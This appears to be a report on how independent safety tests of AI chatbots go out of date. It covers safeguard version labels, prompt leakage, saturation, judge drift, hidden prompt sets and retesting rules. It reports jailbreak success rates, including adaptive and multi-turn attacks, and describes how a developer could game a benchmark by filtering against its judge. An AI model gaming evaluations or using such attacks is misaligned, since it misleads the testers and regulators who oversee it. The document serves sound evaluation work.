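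A version label for safeguards would fix much of this. The company could give each combination of filters, hidden instructions and fallback models a short code or a date, and attach it to every answer, since several versions may be running at once. The audit could then have reported its result for "Fable 5, safeguards of 9 June", and anyone reading it in October could have compared that label with the current one. The label would also have to show which account rules applied to the user.

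The log entry behind each label could be brief:

- the date, and which apps and APIs the change affects
- the subject, such as biology or self-harm
- whether the company expects more blocking or less
- the measured change in both missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones, with the earlier label as the baseline

The last item would have made clear what Axios's 85% referred to. Providing it shouldn't take much new work, because Anthropic evidently already tracks such errors by category. In September it resumed charging for certain blocked requests in three categories, including biology, where it measures few false positives.

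Labels would help honest testers more than attackers. Adiniaev and colleagues recommend repeating audits whenever a product changes, which is difficult for anyone who doesn't know that it has changed. Companies may worry that attackers would use labels to decide when to try again. This concern has some merit, especially just after an emergency fix, and a company could reasonably delay the details for a few weeks. But attackers would learn very little from the label itself, since they can find out whether an old technique still works by trying it.

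To let researchers test an old filter, the company would have to keep its retired classifiers and allow approved researchers to send prompts to them. A label identifying the filter would not be enough. The classifier could return only its decision, with no answer from the model, so researchers could check an old fallback rate without receiving any harmful text.

Testers would still have to take the label partly on trust, but they could check it against their own results. If a fixed prompt set gave very different results in two separate weeks with the same label, and chance couldn't explain the difference, the tester would have good reason to ask the company what change the label didn't cover.

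## How tests wear out and how they are kept current

A misuse test can lose value even if the company changes nothing about its chatbot. Other developers may train on the test's prompts, most products may eventually pass it, and attackers may invent methods it doesn't include. The model that judges the responses may also be retired. Testers can slow this down, but most remedies make results harder to compare or check.

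### Published prompts in training data

Suppose the bookshop's tester publishes the 100 prompts and the shop trains a filter on them. The chatbot now passes the test, but a customer who words the question differently may still get the gardener's name. The improvement on those 100 prompts is real, but readers will take the score as evidence about every way of asking.

Some safety filters are trained on test sets. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose training data includes HarmBench and AdvBench, another published collection of harmful requests. This is a sensible use of the data, and the researchers evaluate the classifier on other sets. But if a company put such a filter in front of its chatbot, a good HarmBench score would be weak evidence that the product handles new requests well.

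Prompts also leak by accident, because new datasets borrow from old ones. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of more psychologically informed refusals, reports that 37 of SORRY-Bench's 440 basic prompts had ended up in its own training data. The researchers removed them before testing. A leak matters much more when it covers most of a test. Leaving in these 37 would have changed little, since a model that refused all of them and 80% of the rest would have scored about 82% instead of 80%.

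Young (2025) tested ten safety classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* and found the largest measured gap in accuracy between old public prompts and new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Young suggests that the classifiers may have been trained on the public prompts.

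That may be part of the explanation, but the new prompts were also different in kind. About half of them presented the harmful request as research or corporate business. The paper counts 1,300 public prompts, but its three published attack sets supply only 900, so the public group also seems to include several hundred ordinary conversations that a filter only had to let through. To isolate the effect of leakage, a tester would need new prompts that match the old ones in style and difficulty.

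The wording of the older sets makes the problem worse. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), AdvBench and HarmBench are full of phrases that seem designed to set off safeguards, such as requests for a "tutorial" or "step-by-step instructions". Even unskilled bad actors rarely write that way. A filter trained on these prompts may learn to detect the phrases rather than the harm, and will then do well on any test that uses the same phrases.

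Modi and colleagues published all 90 of their health disinformation prompts. This lets anyone repeat the study exactly, but it also lets companies train on the prompts. A perfect score on them in 2027 would be less convincing than one in 2025.

### Tests that most models pass

Saturation affects many published sets besides HarmBench and XSTest. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), a large open-weight model with its ordinary safety training refused 92% to 100% of the prompts in six of seven published sets. It refused only 51% in the seventh, but many of the questions in that set are sensitive rather than harmful, so a higher rate wouldn't necessarily be better.

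The test sets in that comparison had 50 to 150 prompts each, too few to separate models with similarly high refusal rates. On 100 prompts, a model that refuses 97 has a 95% confidence interval of 91.5% to 99.0%, and one that refuses 99 has an interval of 94.6% to 99.8%, so a tester couldn't say which was safer.

The health disinformation study reached the same limit with ChatGPT and Claude, neither of which produced any disinformation in 90 attempts. Their true failure rates on such prompts could still be as high as 4%. If the next versions also score zero, the test can't show whether they have improved. It can still show that one has got worse, as Copilot did, so an easy test is still worth running occasionally.

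Some newer tests leave more room for systems to improve. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes the safety benchmark from the industry and research group MLCommons, reserves the grade "Excellent" for systems that break its rules in no more than 0.1% of answers, or 12 answers on 12,000 prompts. No system was close to that when the benchmark came out. A limit this low requires an extremely accurate judge. One that wrongly flagged 0.2% of acceptable answers would flag about 24 from a perfect chatbot and deny it the grade. The paper names judge error as the largest source of uncertainty it observed, so harder prompts alone won't fix this problem.

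### New attacks and retired judges

A fixed set of attacks becomes a weaker test as attackers learn. In a small trial connected with AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval used a tool that revised its prompts based on the target's responses. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Anyone who saw only the 8% would have badly underestimated what a persistent attacker could do to the same system.

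The trial also found that techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others. An old list of attacks may therefore make a product look safer than it is if the attacks were written for other systems.

A new kind of attack can also make an old score irrelevant. Steel and colleagues cite 2025 research by Rahman and others in which multi-turn attacks succeeded 96% of the time against a model that people had considered nearly immune to single-message attacks. The earlier results may still have been accurate for single messages, but they didn't cover the multi-turn attacks that had become the main danger.

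When testers adopt a stronger attack, the success rate will probably jump even if the chatbot hasn't changed. They can avoid reporting this as a decline in safety by running both attacks on the same version of the chatbot before they switch.

Judge models cause a similar problem. Many testers rent a judge from a company, which may withdraw it like any other model. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers 10% of the time. Testers whose judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will report a rate of 13.5%. If the replacement judge misses 5% and wrongly flags 2%, they will report 11.3%, and the chatbot will seem to have improved.

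Real differences between judges could be much larger, since rewording a single judge's instructions could nearly triple one model's harmful rate in Zhang's experiment.

The best protection against a change of judge is to save every answer and have both the old and new judges score a few hundred of them while the old judge is still available. This is easier with an open-weight judge, such as the one in the McGill audit, because anyone can keep a copy. AILuminate's judge is a private combination of several models, which MLCommons plans to keep improving. Outsiders can't rescore old answers with it, so they depend on MLCommons to explain how each new version affects the results.

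### How old the results are when they appear

The delay between testing and publication shortens the time a result is useful to readers. The table compares five of the main tests. The publication date for *Killer Apps* comes from Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026), which covered the findings on 11 March.

| Test | Testing ended | Published | Delay | Known changes in between |
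|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health disinformation | 30 November 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 141 days | New models at OpenAI and Google; age estimates in ChatGPT |
| *Killer Apps* | December 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 70 to 100 days | New models at OpenAI and Google; a fix at Meta; age estimates in ChatGPT |
| McGill audit | June 2026 | 25 June 2026 | At most 24 days | None named after testing; Gemini 3.5 Flash arrived during it |
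| Claude Fable 5 audit | 12 June 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 117 days | New cybersecurity classifier, new biology fallback, retrained biology classifier, then Fable 5.1 |
| GAO covert tests | Spring 2026 | 18 November 2026 | About five to seven months | Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1; all four companies reported improvements |

Faster testing would barely have sped up publication of the two journal studies. Modi and colleagues collected their data in four days and then waited 141 days for publication, and the Fable 5 audit has almost the same pattern. GAO dated its report 16 October but didn't release it to the public until 33 days later. The McGill researchers published their technical brief themselves, which is quicker but doesn't let a journal's reviewers find mistakes before publication.

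A study with a slow review can partly make up for the delay by repeating a sample of its prompts just before publication. Modi and colleagues sent 540 prompts in four days. At that pace, repeating a third of them would have taken less than a day and a half, and the team could have added a short note on whether the main results still held.

People also quote results long after publication. In October 2026, according to *Media Monitor*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) told the New York City Council that OpenAI had claimed a new model was safer but that the group's tests found worse results. This seems to refer to the group's year-old comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o. That comparison may help legislators decide how far to trust a company's assurances, but it was poor evidence about ChatGPT in October 2026.

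### When a company says it has replaced the model

Companies often respond to a bad result by saying that the tested version is out of date. Engadget reports that after *Killer Apps* was published, Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem.

This is a good objection to a headline about what the chatbot does now, but the old failure is still evidence about how carefully the company tests its releases.

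The reply also doesn't show that the replacement is safer. When testers repeated their tests, ChatGPT had improved, Copilot had got worse, and Gemini's overall rate had barely changed. A reader who knows only that a model is newer has little reason to expect any particular result.

A new model may also behave differently in ways the original score didn't measure. In CCDH's comparison, GPT-5 encouraged follow-up prompts 99% of the time, compared with 9% for its predecessor, according to the group's slides on Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU website. For somebody asking about self-harm, a chatbot that keeps offering to continue could be more dangerous even if each answer is no worse.

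When a company says it has replaced a model, it may have done so only in its app. Developers can often use the old model through the API for months, as they can with Fable 5, so other companies' products may still run on it.

A company could make the reply much more persuasive by naming the new version and publishing its results on the same prompts, along with an over-refusal rate. But it needs the prompts to do this, and it can then patch the chatbot against those exact sentences. A tester can check for this by sharing a random half of the prompts that caused failures and withholding the rest. If the new version refuses 95% of the shared prompts but only 60% of the withheld ones, much of the fix is specific to the wording the company saw.

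### Hidden prompt sets

AILuminate is the most developed attempt to keep a large test secret. Three suppliers wrote new prompts covering 12 hazards, and MLCommons divided them at random into two sets of 12,000, with 1,000 for each hazard. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other confidential and uses it for official grades. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set if it suspects models have adapted to the current ones.

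MLCommons now offers the safety test in English, French and Chinese, with a private set of 12,000 prompts in each language. Its guide for developers, *Technical Users*, allows them to publish only results from the official test. A company therefore can't train on the practice prompts and then advertise its practice score.

MLCommons hides the details of the judge as well as the prompts. Otherwise a developer could install the judge as a filter, block every answer it would mark as a violation, and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe product.

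The random division also gives MLCommons a good way to detect training on the practice set, because it should make the two sets about equally hard. If a model failed on 1% of the practice prompts and 3% of the official ones, it would almost certainly have adapted to the practice set.

Because the official prompts are withheld, readers have to trust the tester about the results, though MLCommons lets anyone read 1,200 of the practice prompts. The test also leaves out skilled attackers who adapt to each answer. According to the paper, they would get a much higher rate of unsafe responses.

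A hidden prompt is also no longer completely hidden once a tester sends it, because the company can log what arrives through its API. Contracts can forbid the company from keeping or using the prompts, but the tester has to trust it to comply.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that Google ran with MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and two other organisations. They put a Gemini Flash Lite model and the confidential test prompts into a sealed computing environment, so that Google couldn't see the prompts and the testers couldn't see the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

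This looks most useful for tests about weapons or hacking, where the prompts themselves may be dangerous. It is less useful to a journalist, because the company has to cooperate and the pilot tested a model rather than the public app with its memory, account rules and hidden instructions. Anyone who tests the app in the ordinary way still reveals every prompt to the company.

### Fresh prompts or comparable scores

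Hidden prompts still become outdated as misuse changes, so testers have to replace some of them. But every replacement makes the new score harder to compare with the old one. Suppose the bookshop's tester writes a tougher set of prompts in autumn and is able to run both sets on both versions of the chatbot. The figures are attack success rates.

| | Spring prompts | Autumn prompts |
|---|---|---|
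| Spring version | 15% | 30% |
| Autumn version | 8% | 20% |

The autumn version did better than the spring version on both sets, but a tester who ran each set only when it was new would compare 15% with 20% and report that the chatbot had got worse. The tester needs the 30% figure to see the improvement, and can get it only if the spring version is still available.

If that figure had been 12%, the new version would have done better on the old prompts and worse on the new ones, which might mean that the company had trained it on the old set.

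When the earlier version is gone, the next best design is to keep a core set of prompts unchanged and add new ones each round. A tester with 200 prompts might keep 100 as the core and write 100 new ones each time. The core shows change over time, and the new prompts show how the product handles current topics and attacks. The tester should report the two results separately, because a combined score could rise just because the new prompts were harder.

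The core prompts take half of the testing effort, and they will eventually leak or become too easy. Replacing a tenth of them at a time is better than replacing them all at once, provided the tester runs the outgoing and incoming prompts on the same version of the chatbot. The core prompts should stay private, even if the tester publishes the others after each round.

Grading scales can create the same conflict even when the prompts don't change. All of AILuminate's grades except "Excellent" depend on how a system compares with a reference based on the two best-scoring small open-weight models. As those models improve, the standard rises. A chatbot that breaks the rules in 1% of answers gets "Good" if the reference rate is also 1%, "Fair" if the reference falls to 0.5%, and "Poor" if it falls to 0.3%.

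This keeps the test demanding and shows buyers how a product compares with others available. However, a chatbot can drop two grades even if none of its answers get worse, so the percentage is a better way to follow it over time.

### Live leaderboards, triggered retests and expiry dates

A live leaderboard adds new models as they appear, which avoids the long wait for publication. Artificial Analysis runs one for its Safety Index and also keeps the launch article with the results as they stood on 1 December 2026. Keeping both is useful because a buyer wants the current table, while a researcher may need to check a figure quoted months earlier.

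A single old result can make a leaderboard out of date. If the firm tested one model in December and another the following June, the first model's filters may have changed several times since its test. Each row therefore needs its own test date, and somebody has to pay to repeat the older tests. Leaks are also a risk, since four of the index's five parts are versions of public tests.

Adiniaev and colleagues recommend auditing models after each update, using a procedure that works on any company's model. Automated audits are cheap enough to run that often, at least in API fees, but companies don't announce every update.

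A tester can deal with unannounced changes to a chatbot by sending it a small fixed set of prompts every week and running the full audit when the results shift by more than a set threshold. If chance alone crosses the threshold in 5% of weeks, the tester will run two or three unnecessary audits a year. A stricter threshold, which chance crosses in 1% of weeks, cuts this to about one every two years but will miss more small changes.

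An expiry date could help when nobody repeats a test. The tester might state that a figure applies for 90 days or until the company announces a relevant change, whichever comes first. Any number of days is somewhat arbitrary, and the company can change a filter the day after a test. But a date would at least make journalists and politicians check the figure before citing it as current.

With a 90-day limit, the results of the health disinformation study, the Fable 5 audit and GAO's tests would all have expired before publication. They can still be published, but their headlines should be in the past tense.

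### Rules on repeated testing and outside access

Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would apply to public chatbots as well as social media. Steel and colleagues say the bill would create an independent regulator and require companies to act responsibly, protect children, assess risks and be open about their safety measures. The duties they describe don't include a fixed schedule for repeating tests. They argue that the obligations should be continuous, with repeated independent audits instead of a single compliance check.

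They base this mainly on the differences between the two Gemini versions, some of which could be due to chance. Fable 5 is a better example, because a single inspection in June would have missed all its later filter changes.

The European Union requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Companies can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to update their safety reports after significant changes and, for their most capable models, at least every six months, with some exceptions.

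Six months is a long time for a product like Fable 5, so the duty to update after a significant change matters more than the regular deadline. The code also focuses on very severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so a company could follow it closely without repeatedly testing how its app answers a teenager who asks about self-harm.

Voluntary promises have a similar gap. Steel and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 and have their own frameworks for dangerous capabilities. These frameworks cover catastrophic risks rather than everyday ones such as bullying. None of the four companies has signed Canada's 2023 voluntary code for generative AI.

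Company rules restrict independent testers. The four companies generally don't let outsiders audit the safeguards in their public apps, according to Steel and colleagues, and they publish no data on incidents. Opening a new account for every conversation would give cleaner results but could break the platforms' terms. Posing as teenagers, as child-safety groups do in their tests, could also break them.

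These restrictions are a bigger problem for repeated testing. A suspended account doesn't necessarily ruin a one-off test, and it didn't ruin GAO's, but a monthly audit needs comparable accounts all year. If a company closes one in June, the tester can't be sure whether July's results differ because the product changed or because the account did.

Companies could approve testers in advance and exempt their accounts from suspension, but they would then know which accounts were running tests and could give them stricter settings than the public gets. It would be safer for a regulator to hold the list of test accounts and reveal it to the company only after the audit. The company would promise not to punish testers who follow published rules, and would restore any account it closed by mistake.
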